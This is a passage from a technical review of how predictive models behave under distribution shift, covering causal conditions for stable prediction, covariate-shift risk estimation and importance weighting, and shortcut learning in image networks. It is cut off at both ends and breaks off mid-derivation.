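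The third column assumes faithfulness and that X doesn't reveal U. The last three graphs are typical of diagnosis, where a disease produces the signs that doctors measure. The condition fails in all three, even in the fifth, where U is unrelated to the disease. A developer who checked only whether age and illness were associated at the original clinic would miss the failure in the fifth graph.

### Adding an input can help or harm

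Skin damage created the condition when the model gained it as an input. An extra input can also destroy the condition, as Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, show with a small model:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + U + noise

X₁ and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. U is constant within each population but differs between populations, and it equals 0 in the source. There, the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both inputs is their average, which reduces the error to 0.5, so a developer using only source data would include X₂.

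If U = c in the target, X₂ shifts by c and the prediction by c/2, so the error becomes 0.5 + c²/4. Once c exceeds about 1.4, the model with two inputs does worse than the model that uses only X₁. At c = 4, their errors are 4.5 and 1, respectively. In the graph, X₁ → Y → X₂ ← U, X₂ is a collider between Y and U, which does no harm unless the model uses X₂ as an input.

X₂ is risky because U affects it, not because it is an effect of the label. If another effect, X₃ = Y + noise, is unaffected by U, a model with X₁ and X₃ has an error of 0.5 in every population. This matches the risky model's error in the source population, without the risk. Regression on pooled data from several populations only partly removes the dependence on X₂. Pfister and colleagues calculate that it gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + Var(U)), where Var(U) is the variance of U across those populations. The weight approaches zero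 only as the variance grows without limit, so a regression trained on mild changes remains exposed to severe ones.

### Selection diagrams

The graphs so far show how U relates to X and Y, but not which parts of the system differ between two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams add this information. For each variable whose mechanism might differ, they draw an extra node S with an arrow into that variable, and moving from source to target means changing the value of S. A variable without an S arrow is assumed to work the same way in both populations. Latent shift is the diagram in which the only such arrow is S → U. Every path from S to Y then passes through U, so inputs that separate U from Y also separate S from Y.

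One of their examples shows why the position of S matters. Researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to apply the results in New York. They recorded language proficiency, which depends on age, but not age itself, and the proficiency scores differ between the cities. If the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills younger, the average effect of the treatment is the same in both cities. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may differ. Both explanations fit the observed distribution of treatment, outcome and proficiency, so the researchers need other knowledge to tell whether the cities differ in age or in how people learn.

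Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables T *S-admissible* if T and X together d-separate Y from S in the graph with every arrow into X deleted. They delete these arrows because X is a treatment in their problem, and random assignment overrides its usual causes. If T is S-admissible, the effect of the treatment given T is the same in both populations.

For plain prediction, the arrows into X must stay in the diagram, which can change whether a structure satisfies the condition. Suppose doctors in one city give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, while doctors in another give it to everyone. Severity also affects survival, so the diagram contains S → X ← severity → Y, where S marks the difference between the cities. With the arrows into X deleted, S has no connection to Y, and the drug's effect is the same in both cities. But a model trained in the first city to predict survival from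 whether a patient took the drug will go wrong in the second, where taking the drug no longer indicates severe illness. The condition for such a model is that its inputs d-separate S from Y in the original diagram.

Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing the S nodes takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph of one population. They think the extra work is worthwhile because the usual alternative is to list things that might go wrong. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

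### Invariant causal prediction

Often nobody knows enough to draw the graph. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) instead start from data collected in several environments, such as different experiments, and look for sets of inputs whose relationship to Y is the same in every environment.

Suppose the environments can differ in any way that doesn't interfere with how Y itself arises, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its direct causes. Then the equation for Y, including its noise, is the same in every environment, so P(Y | direct causes) is too. In a causal graph, Y is also independent of any variable it doesn't affect, given all its direct causes. A model whose inputs are exactly the direct causes of Y therefore meets the independence condition for any U that is not an effect of Y, and is safe against a change in that U. This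 is not guaranteed if the model uses indirect causes instead or omits some of the direct ones.

The method tests every subset of the inputs and rejects a subset if the regression of Y on it differs significantly between environments. It then outputs the inputs that appear in all the remaining subsets. With tests at the 5% level, the output contains only true direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the true set of causes has at least a 95% chance of not being rejected, and whenever it is not rejected, every input common to all the remaining subsets must belong to it.

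In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more when the experimenters had disabled other genes than when they hadn't. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene alone was a surviving set. Peters and colleagues say only that it satisfies the assumption "at least approximately", because a test that finds no difference can't show that none exists.

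The method outputs only the inputs that all surviving sets share, and this overlap may not predict equally well in every environment. If two inputs are exact copies of each other, a model can use either, so both one-input sets survive and their overlap is empty. The output is also empty when there is only one environment. This caution suits researchers who want to avoid false claims about causes, but a developer who wants a predictor needs one of the surviving sets, not their overlap.

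### Stable sets

Pfister and colleagues, whose main aim is to predict Y, call a set of inputs *intervention stable* if it d-separates Y from every variable that drives changes between environments. They prove that the expected value of Y given a stable set is the same in all environments, including unobserved ones. Their framework allows no hidden variables other than these drivers, and the drivers cannot act on Y directly. Under these assumptions, the direct causes of Y always form a stable set. Other sets can also be stable, and some predict Y better than the direct causes do.

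To find the best one, they begin with the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps predict Y in an unchanging population. Next they discard every direct effect of Y that a driver of change acts on, together with everything downstream of it. The *stable blanket* is the smallest set of the remaining inputs that carries all their information about Y. It consists of the direct causes of Y, the direct effects that are left, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the small model above, it keeps X₁ and X₃ and drops X₂. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if nothing changes between environments, and only the direct causes if everything except Y's own mechanism changes.

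Among all sets of variables whose predictions carry over, the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error. This matters because models restricted to direct causes discard useful information and, on real tabular data, have generally predicted worse even in new populations.

When some variables are hidden, there may be no set of inputs that keeps a predictor stable. Suppose a driver of change U affects X, X affects Y, and an unrecorded H affects both X and Y. If the model leaves X out, U reaches Y through X. If the model includes X, it opens the collider between U and H, and U reaches Y through H. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, shows that with hidden variables, the drivers of change must not act directly on Y. They also must not act directly on any variable linked to Y by a chain of hidden common causes, unless each such chain contains a collider that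 has no effect on Y and the model can omit that collider and everything downstream of it. There may also be several stable sets to choose from. In one of Xiang's graphs with eight inputs, one stable set has five inputs and another has four, and they share only two.

Two other papers consider what to do when exact stability is not achievable. An input may help predict Y only because it is a proxy for an unobserved cause of Y. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) keeps such an input unless a shift disrupts its link to that cause badly enough. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) allows the mechanism that generates Y to change, and separates the part of P(Y | X) that stays fixed from the part that depends on the environment.

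### When the disease causes the signal: Blaas and colleagues

Many models diagnose heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG) alone, even when the patient's age and weight are recorded. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) ask when leaving out such information is a mistake. They compare two causal graphs. In both, the disease Y and a patient characteristic U affect the signal X, but the graphs differ in how U and Y are related.

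In the *causal relation* graph, U also causes Y. A high body mass index, for example, can thicken the wall of the heart's main pumping chamber and also affects the ECG. The distribution of U changes while P(Y | U) and P(X | Y, U) stay fixed, as in latent shift, except that here U is recorded.

In the *spurious relation* graph, U and Y have a common cause but neither affects the other. P(Y) and P(X | Y, U) stay fixed, but P(U | Y) changes. Much of the machine-learning literature on shortcuts assumes this graph. Blaas and colleagues object that a fixed P(Y) is often unrealistic in medicine, since an older population will have more heart disease.

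Their proposition concerns the causal relation. P(Y | X, U) is the same in source and target, whereas P(Y | X) and P(Y) in general are not. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, U) = P(X | Y, U) · P(Y | U) / P(X | U)

Both factors in the numerator are fixed by assumption. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all values of Y, so it is fixed too. P(U) appears in neither, so changing it has no effect. The rest of the proposition follows from the formulas for latent shift. The result also holds for several characteristics at once, however they are related, if each affects both the disease and the signal.

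In the spurious relation, a model that uses X alone is not safe when U shifts, and adding U as an input does not fix this. U is a collider between whatever shifts it and the common cause it shares with Y, so conditioning on U opens a path from the source of the shift to Y. Conditioning on X opens the same path because X is an effect of U.

#### Three simulations

Blaas and colleagues illustrate this with a two-valued U, a two-valued Y and a signal that follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, whose centre depends on both. They give these parameters:

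| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between U and Y | Causal | Causal | Spurious |
| Chances of disease | P(Y=0 \| U=0) = 0.2; P(Y=1 \| U=1) = 0.9 | P(Y=0 \| U=0) = 0.15; P(Y=1 \| U=1) = 0.3 | P(Y=1) = 0.22 |
| Centre of X when U=0 | Healthy −1, ill 1 | Healthy −1, ill 0.92 | Healthy −3.4, ill −0.5 |
| Centre of X when U=1 | Healthy 3, ill −3 | Healthy 0.07, ill 1.38 | Healthy −1.7, ill 0 |
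| Source population | P(U=1) = 0.4 | P(U=1) = 0.5 in the text, 0.1 in a chart caption | P(U=0 \| Y=0) = P(U=1 \| Y=1) = 0.2 |

They compare each source-trained predictor with an ideal one that has the same inputs but uses the target's probabilities. As with Table B, only the gap between the two predictors measures the harm done by outdated probabilities. They also test a method by Makar and colleagues that learns a representation of X independent of U, with settings chosen to favour it.

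In Scenario 1, a high value of the signal suggests disease when U = 0 and health when U = 1. The predictor with both inputs matches its ideal counterpart at every value of P(U=1). The predictor with X alone does worse than its own ideal counterpart, and Blaas and colleagues report that it does worse than a random predictor once P(U=1), which was 0.4 in training, exceeds 0.8. The invariant representation isn't robust either, though it does better than the X-only predictor in some targets and worse in others.

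The printed parameters don't reproduce the claim about random prediction. Taken literally, they make the X-only predictor right for 92% of cases when everyone has U = 1. The claim roughly fits if 0.2 is the chance that Y is 1, not 0, when U = 0, and if "random" means always predicting the more common label. On that reading, the X-only predictor is right for 78% of cases in the source and 79% in a target where everyone has U = 1, so someone tracking only its accuracy would see no problem. But in that target, predicting that everyone is ill would be right for 90% of cases, and an ideal predictor with the same signal would be right for 99.9%.

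Scenario 2 has the same causal graph, but the shift does almost no harm. The disease affects the signal in much the same way for both values of U, so knowing U adds little once X is known. With the same correction to the parameters, the X-only predictor stays within two percentage points of the ideal in targets where U is always 0 or always 1, whether the source share was 0.5 or 0.1. P(Y | X) is not exactly stable, but the difference changes few diagnoses.

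In Scenario 3, neither source-trained predictor is robust, and which one does better depends on the parameters and the size of the shift. The invariant representation is slightly more robust than the X-only predictor. Methods like this, which make predictions independent of U, suit some spurious relations but can fail when U causes the disease, as in Scenario 1.

#### Electrocardiograms and age

Blaas and colleagues ran a test on real signals from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients. They trained a neural network to detect four groups of abnormalities, with and without the patient's age as an input. Then they drew test sets in which the share of patients over 74 rose from 25%, as in the training data, to 90%.

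To find out which graph applied, they first counted how often each diagnosis occurred in each of four age bands. The rates stayed roughly constant across the test sets, as the causal relation requires. This result was almost guaranteed, because they had created the shift by resampling patients according to age band. Developers can run the same check on labelled data from a real target, but the result here is no evidence that data from two real hospitals would pass.

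Both networks generally did worse as the patients got older. Adding age helped a little for heart attacks and for disorders of electrical conduction, but not consistently across the four groups. It did not reduce the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. Blaas and colleagues conclude that these data resemble Scenario 2. They rule out the explanation that the ECG fully reveals age, since a model that predicted age from the signal explained only 64% of the variance in age. A disease may affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects the risk of disease, or the network may not have learned to use age properly.

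The experiment can't show how much of the decline came from outdated probabilities and how much from older patients being harder to diagnose. The simulations could separate the two because the ideal predictor was available. The shifted subsets of the ECG data, at about 3,500 recordings, were too small to train one. Ranking and accuracy also don't show whether the label probabilities were still correct. If the predictor underestimated every older patient's risk by the same factor, the ranking among them would be unchanged.

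## What the condition leaves open: average error, unseen inputs and imperfect models

The ECG networks may have done worse on older patients because older patients are harder to diagnose. This can happen even when the independence condition holds exactly. The condition fixes the label probabilities at each input, but a predictor's overall accuracy also depends on how often each input occurs.

Table A is an example. At both clinics, the best rule is to treat patients with a raised result as ill and everyone else as healthy. The rule is right for 80% of patients with a raised result and 90% of those with a normal one, so its accuracy is

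source: 0.40 · 80% + 0.60 · 90% = 86.0%

target: 0.56 · 80% + 0.44 · 90% = 84.4%

The new clinic has more patients with raised results, who are harder to classify. No other rule based on the test result could do better there. A different change in the age mix could have raised the accuracy, because it would be 88% at a clinic with only younger patients and 84% at one with only older patients.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the label probabilities have changed. In Table A it falls although they are the same, whereas in the first of Blaas and colleagues' simulations it hardly moved although they had changed a great deal. The same goes for any measure that averages a loss over patients. If r(x) is the average loss of a fixed predictor at input x, its risk in the target is

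R = Σₓ q(x) · r(x)

As long as P(Y | X) stays the same, so does r(x), and only the weights q(x) change.

### Prediction error modifiers

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a prediction error modifier if the size of a model's errors tends to vary with it. When such a variable has a different distribution in the target, the model's average error will usually differ too. Whether a variable is a modifier depends on the model and on the measure of error. The test result in Table A is a modifier because the rule is wrong for 20% of patients with a raised result and 10% of those with a normal result. If 20% of patients with a normal result were ill, the rule would be wrong equally often for both groups, and its accuracy would be 80% at every clinic.

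Age is also a modifier in Table A, even though it doesn't change the probability of illness once the result is known. The rule is wrong for 16% of older patients and 12% of younger ones, because older patients have more raised results. For any given result, the model's probabilities are equally right for both groups, but a hospital that audits the model by age group will find the gap in error rates and may conclude that the model misjudges older patients.

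The effect can be large. Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated an outcome that follows the curve 1 + X + 0.5X², plus random noise that grows with X. People with high X were more likely to belong to the target population. A model of the correct form had a mean squared error of 22.5 in the source population and 45.8 in the target. The curve is the same in both populations, but the error roughly doubled because outcomes in the target are noisier.

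### Estimating the error before any outcomes arrive

If the label probabilities carry over, a hospital can estimate a model's risk for its own patients before diagnosing any of them. It needs labelled records from the source and unlabelled inputs from a sample of its own patients. Steingrimsson and colleagues derive two formulas for this estimate, and Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) develop them further in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*.

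The first formula averages the source's conditional loss over the target's inputs:

R = E_target[r(X)], where r(x) = E_source[loss | X = x]

In Table A this gives 0.56 · 20% + 0.44 · 10% = 15.6%, which is the error rate at the new clinic.

The second formula reweights the losses of individual source patients:

R = E_source[w(X) · loss], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The weight is 0.56/0.40 = 1.4 for a raised result and 0.44/0.60 = 0.73 for a normal one. At the original clinic, 8% of patients are healthy with a raised result and 6% are ill with a normal one. Weighting these two kinds of error gives 1.4 · 8% + 0.73 · 6%, which is again 15.6%.

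Analysts rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it by pooling the records of both clinics and calculating the odds that a patient with a given x came from the target clinic. If each clinic supplies 1,000 records, 560 target patients and 400 source patients have a raised result, so the odds that a patient with a raised result came from the target clinic are 1.4. If the target clinic supplies only 500 records, all the odds halve, and rescaling the weights to average one in the source corrects this. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the unknown proportions in which the two populations enter the data only multiply the weights by a constant.

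Estimating these odds is an ordinary classification problem, which is usually easier with many inputs than estimating p(x) and q(x) separately. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) also avoid estimating the two densities. They model w(x) as a sum of bell curves centred on target inputs, and choose the heights of the curves to bring w(x) · p(x) as close as possible to q(x). Neither method uses labels.

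Both risk formulas depend on overlap and on P(Y | X) being the same in the two populations. The first also requires a correct model of the average loss at each input, and the second requires a correct model of the odds. Morrison and colleagues combine them in a "doubly robust" estimator that requires only one of the two models to be right. It starts from the first formula and adds the weighted average, over source patients, of the difference between each patient's actual loss and the loss model's prediction. These differences average zero under any weights if the loss model is right. If the weights are right instead, the differences measure how wrong the loss model is for target patients, and adding them cancels its error. Morrison and colleagues used the estimator to predict how a lung cancer model built on data from a screening trial would perform among Americans eligible for screening.

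The predictor being evaluated does not need to be correct, or even good, or to use all the inputs that make the independence condition hold. For example, an analyst with complete patient records from both clinics can estimate the error of a risk calculator that uses only five items from each record.

The formulas can fail if only the average outcome at each input carries over. For example, if patients with the same inputs have the same average blood pressure in both towns but vary more around it in the second, a model's predictions are still the best possible, but its squared error is larger than either formula gives. Steingrimsson and colleagues give a similar example. This failure cannot happen with a yes-or-no label, because its average is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

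In *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) derive similar formulas for sensitivity and the area under the curve, which are not plain averages of a loss. To estimate sensitivity, they average P(Y = 1 | X) over all target patients, counting it as zero for those the model doesn't flag, and divide by the average without those zeros substituted. For Table A this is (0.56 · 80%)/49.2%, or 91.1%, which matches the test's actual sensitivity at the new clinic.

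### Inputs that the source never contained

All of this depends on overlap. Under latent shift, changing the proportions of groups already in the source cannot produce entirely new inputs. The target's q(x) is the sum of p(x | u) · q(u) over the groups, so q(x)/p(x) cannot exceed the largest value of q(u)/p(u). In Table A, the older group's share grows by a factor of 1.8, so no test result becomes more than 1.8 times as common. New inputs can appear if the target includes a group absent from the source, such as children, or if P(X | U) also changes, perhaps because a new machine can record higher values.

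The source's label probabilities are undefined for inputs that never occur in it, because P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of x, and both are zero. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this undermines the usual measure of concept shift, which averages the gap between the source's and the target's label probabilities over one population's inputs. If some of those inputs never occur in the other population, any label probabilities for them are consistent with that population's data, so the average is arbitrary.

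Chen and Xia's alternative compares inputs that are near each other but not necessarily identical. They first pair source inputs with target inputs, as if planning to move one population onto the other as cheaply as possible. Writing γ for such a pairing, they define

covariate shift = min over γ of { E_γ[distance between x_S and x_T] + β · H(γ) }

γ*-concept shift = E_γ*[distance between P_S(Y | x_S) and P_T(Y | x_T)]

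Here x_S and x_T are the source and target inputs in a pair, and γ* is the pairing that minimizes the objective. H(γ) measures how far the pairing departs from matching inputs at random, so the second term makes the pairing more diffuse. When β is above zero, exactly one pairing minimizes the objective, and the measure is well defined even if the two populations have no inputs in common. Chen and Xia use these quantities to bound the error in the target.

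The new measure can be positive when P(Y | X) has not changed, so a developer cannot conclude from a positive value that the independence condition has failed. In Table A with β = 0, the optimal plan pairs source and target patients so that both have raised results in 40% of pairs and both have normal results in 44%. In the remaining 16%, a source patient with a normal result is paired with a target patient with a raised one. Their chances of illness differ by 70 percentage points, so the γ*-concept shift is 0.16 · 0.7 = 0.112. Chen and Xia prove that their measure equals the usual one when β is zero, P(X) is the same in both populations and inputs determine labels exactly.

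Another way around the problem is to look only at inputs that can occur in both populations. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a "shared distribution" of such inputs to separate the effect of a change in P(X) from that of a change in P(Y | X). It compares the predictor's average loss at each of these inputs between source and target. Inputs that can occur in only one population count towards the change in P(X).

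#### What a model does beyond its data

A model returns an ordinary-looking prediction even for a new kind of input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how this happens in networks that divide the input space into regions and apply a simple function in each. The outermost regions have no outer boundary because no data lay further out to create one, so the network extends whatever straight line or constant value it had at the edge of the data.

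More data from the same range cannot show whether the extension is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that for any finite range of training inputs, infinitely many processes agree within that range to any chosen precision and differ arbitrarily outside it. One of its examples is sin(x) between −π and π. The first five terms of the Taylor series, a polynomial of degree nine, stay within 0.01 of sin(x) throughout that interval, but at 2π the polynomial is about 11.9 and sin(x) is 0.

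Extrapolation can still succeed, and trained networks often do better outside their data than pessimistic theory implies. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error bounds for inputs beyond the training range. It shows that how far the bounds reach depends on how regular the true function is, and the developer has to justify that regularity separately. For example, a doctor can know that age is irrelevant given the test result without knowing whether the risk keeps rising above the highest result in the records.

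#### More inputs, less overlap

Adding inputs often makes independence more believable, as when Zadrozny advised including every variable that affects selection, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve. In the extreme case where the clinic's name is an input, the label is trivially independent of the clinic given the inputs, but no target patient has inputs that could have occurred in the source.

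*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses this tension in studies that compare treated with untreated patients. Many methods need "strict overlap", meaning that everyone's probability of being in each group, given their inputs, stays above a fixed minimum. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how much the two groups' average inputs can differ, and that the limit tightens as the number of inputs grows. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), this means that the differences in averages cannot persist in every input as more inputs are added.

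Small differences between clinics add up across many inputs. Suppose one input follows a bell curve at both clinics, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart. If the clinics are equally large, a classifier using only that input can identify a patient's clinic 56% of the time. With 100 independent inputs that each differ this much, it can do so 93% of the time. Most target patients are then unlike nearly everyone in the source, even though no single measurement looks unusual.

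Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues combine several studies and require each target input to be possible in at least one of them, so the studies together can cover a broader population than any single study.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Even with full overlap and unchanged label probabilities, a model may be too simple to represent P(Y | X). For example, if an outcome always equals x² and the source's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the straight line with the smallest mean squared error is 4x − 8/3. If the target's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the best line there is 2x − 2/3. The curve is the same in both populations, but the best line changes because the target's inputs lie on a flatter part of it.

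The source line's mean squared error is 1.42 in both populations, but the best line for the target population has an error of 0.09 there.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that a correctly specified model doesn't have this problem. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual label. At any input, the true probabilities have the smallest expected loss. A correctly specified model has a parameter setting that gives the true probabilities everywhere, so that setting is best at every input and therefore best on average for any P(X). A misspecified model has no such setting, so its parameters have to balance errors at some inputs against errors at others, and the best balance depends on P(X).

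#### Shimodaira's weights and Storkey's reply

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira proposed making this trade according to the target's distribution of inputs. When fitting the model, the analyst multiplies each source case's contribution by q(x)/p(x). In the example of the curve, cases with inputs below 2 get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, so the fit recovers the target's best line. Shimodaira showed that with enough data, these weights are best for a misspecified model, while unweighted fitting is best for a correct one. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between the two.

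Steingrimsson and colleagues' simulation illustrates both points. They fitted a curve of the correct form and a straight line, each with and without weights. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over 10,000 repetitions.

| Model | Fitting | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of the correct form | Unweighted | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Curve of the correct form | Weighted | 22.8 | 46.2 |
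| Straight line | Unweighted | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line | Weighted | 43.6 | 58.0 |

Weighting reduced the straight line's error in the target but slightly increased the curve's. Using the correct curve reduced the error far more than weighting the wrong line did. The risk formula that reweights source losses gave estimates within 0.1 of the true target error in all four cases.

In his 2009 chapter, Storkey responded to the case for reweighting by arguing that reweighting amounts to changing the model class. Someone who uses 4x − 8/3 for one population and 2x − 2/3 for another evidently doesn't believe a single line describes the relationship. A model that allows a curve could serve both populations without knowing the target's inputs in advance.

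Sugiyama and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in 2008, that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. They agreed that such a model removes the bias, but pointed out that its estimates vary greatly when data are limited. In practice a developer has to settle for a moderately complex model, and usually chooses it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on source cases held out from fitting. The ordinary cross-validation score estimates error in the source, so it needs weights too. In the simulation, the unweighted line has a lower source error than the weighted one (34.5 against 43.6) but a higher target error.

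Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that when the model is correct and there is enough data, no method can guarantee a substantially smaller error than ordinary maximum likelihood, which fits the model to the source without weights. This strengthened the case against weighting correct models, because Shimodaira had compared the unweighted fit only with weighted ones. They also showed that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer however much data it has, in cases where the weighted fit finds the right one. Their proof that weighting is optimal covers only certain specially constructed cases.

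So the dispute depends largely on how close modern models come to being correct. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) responds that misspecification occurs in flexible models too. It also mentions the observation, which favours Storkey's side, that weights affect neural networks early in training but stop mattering once the network separates the classes. Storkey's advice seems the better starting point when there are enough data to fit a flexible model, though such a model may still learn a shortcut. Weights are more useful when the model has to stay simple, as with a risk score that doctors calculate by hand.

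### Too few cases in the right place

Weighting also makes the fit less stable if p(x) is small where q(x) is large, because a few source cases get very large weights and dominate it. Suppose a single input follows a bell curve with the same spread in both populations, but its centre is two standard deviations higher in the target. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted source cases are then only about as informative as 18 unweighted cases from the target. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) propose a compromise. They fit several models, weighting cases by the estimated ratio q(x)/p(x) raised to different powers between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), and then average the models in proportions chosen from the data.

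Leaving out the weights doesn't remove the underlying shortage of data. Ge and colleagues calculate the excess risk of a correctly specified linear regression, meaning its risk beyond that of the true relationship. Let there be d independent inputs with variance 1 in the source. In the target, their averages shift by a total distance a and their variance is σ². With n source cases, the excess risk is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

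(a² + σ²d) / n

With nine inputs and no change in variance, a shift of three standard deviations doubles the excess risk, because a² and σ²d are both 9. A shift raises the risk because an error in an estimated slope causes a larger prediction error the further the inputs are from the source's average. Doubling the number of source cases would offset the increase.

Rare values of U often cause such shortages. For example, a source might have 5,000 patients, of whom 2% are older. If a very high test result occurs in 10% of older patients and 0.1% of younger ones, only about 15 source patients will have one. Suppose 80% of people with such a result are ill, whatever their age, so the independence condition holds. The share who are ill among those 15 patients will still typically differ from 80% by about ten percentage points. At a new clinic where 60% of patients are older, 6% of patients will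 have a very high result and receive this poor estimate.

Weighting would count each of those 15 patients about 20 times without making the estimate more precise. A model that assumes risk changes smoothly with the test result can also learn from patients whose results are merely high, but its estimate is only as accurate as that assumption. Unlike in Table B, more records from the original clinic would help, and records of older patients would help most.

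## Why trained networks can fail although the condition holds

Someone who can see the bird in a photograph learns nothing more about its species from whether the background is a lake or a field. If the background is the changed variable U, the label is therefore nearly independent of U given the image, and a predictor with the correct label probabilities would keep working if ducks appeared in fields more often. Neural networks trained on such photographs often do much worse after this kind of change.

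The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2020. *SwordBench* (2026) describes how they took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species and replaced the backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

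| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these training images. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, because a network can have high average accuracy and still fail on ducks in fields.

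### From the image to the score

The independence condition ensures that an ideal predictor still works after the confounders change. A real network first computes a representation h(X), a list of numbers that summarises the image, and then turns it into a score. Y and U can be independent given X but dependent given h(X). The same problem arose at the clinic, where merging "high" and "very high" results made age informative again.

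In the extreme case, h(X) retains only the background. In the training images, 85% of birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of birds on land. If the same birds were spread evenly over both backgrounds, 23% of the birds on each would be waterbirds. A network that had perfectly learned the training percentages would then be badly wrong, although a person could still identify every bird.

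Real networks usually retain more than that. Researchers have refitted only the last layer of networks trained on Waterbirds, using images balanced across the four groups. This layer turns the representation into a score. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% for this method with ResNet-50, a common image network. The representation must therefore have contained enough information about the bird, but the original last layer used it poorly.

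### Does the shortcut add information?

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) separates two situations that are both called shortcut learning. A feature is stable if its relationship to the label is the same in every environment. A stable feature is *fully informative* if the label is independent of the rest of the input once the feature is known, and *partially informative* if the rest of the input still helps predict the label.

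Two versions of a data set of coloured handwritten digits illustrate the difference. In one, the digit's shape determines the label and the colour only tends to agree with it, so the independence condition holds and an ideal predictor ignores colour. In the other, the designers corrupted the labels with noise, and the colour carries information about the corrupted label that the shape lacks. Suppose that the shape agrees with a two-valued label 75% of the time and the colour 90% of the time, independently given the label, and that both labels are equally common. When shape and colour disagree, the colour is right in 75% of cases, so an ideal predictor follows the colour. If the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the target, it is right in about 4% of such cases. The independence condition therefore fails in this version, and a network that follows the colour has learned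 the source's label probabilities correctly.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data sets labelled by people have fully informative stable features, because the labellers looked at the object. Blurred photographs are an exception, because the labeller may have used the background too.

But a feature that is fully informative to a person may be only partially informative to a network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Networks trained on this version had an area under the curve of 0.92 on new images with the same pattern. Their score fell to 0.79 when half the test images of each animal had the watermark, and to 0.86 when none did. Networks trained on images without watermarks scored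 0.90 on new images without watermarks.

The watermark therefore improved performance in the source from about 0.90 to 0.92. It would not have helped a person, who can already tell a cat from a dog, but these networks sometimes couldn't, so it gave them information about the label beyond what they could extract from the animal. A network that recognised the animals perfectly would have benefited less.

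Clark and colleagues also tested whether attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, would reveal the shortcut. All five methods they tried highlighted the watermark, even for networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the watermark had been linked to the class explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area. A highlighted area is thus poor evidence of a shortcut. Changing the watermark and measuring accuracy, as they did, gives much better evidence.

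### Two features and slow training

Imperfect recognition can't be the whole explanation, because training can produce reliance on a shortcut even when the stable feature is perfect and easy to use. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the simplest tasks on which this happens. Their smallest one has two inputs. The stable feature s always equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut z also takes the values +1 and −1, and agrees with the label with probability p. The model's score is

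score = a · s + b · z

and it predicts the sign of the score. The margin of a case is its label times its score, which is positive when the prediction is right. Cases where the shortcut agrees with the label have margin a + b, and exceptions have margin a − b. The best choice is obviously b = 0.

Take p = 0.9 and train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logarithmic one, the average loss is

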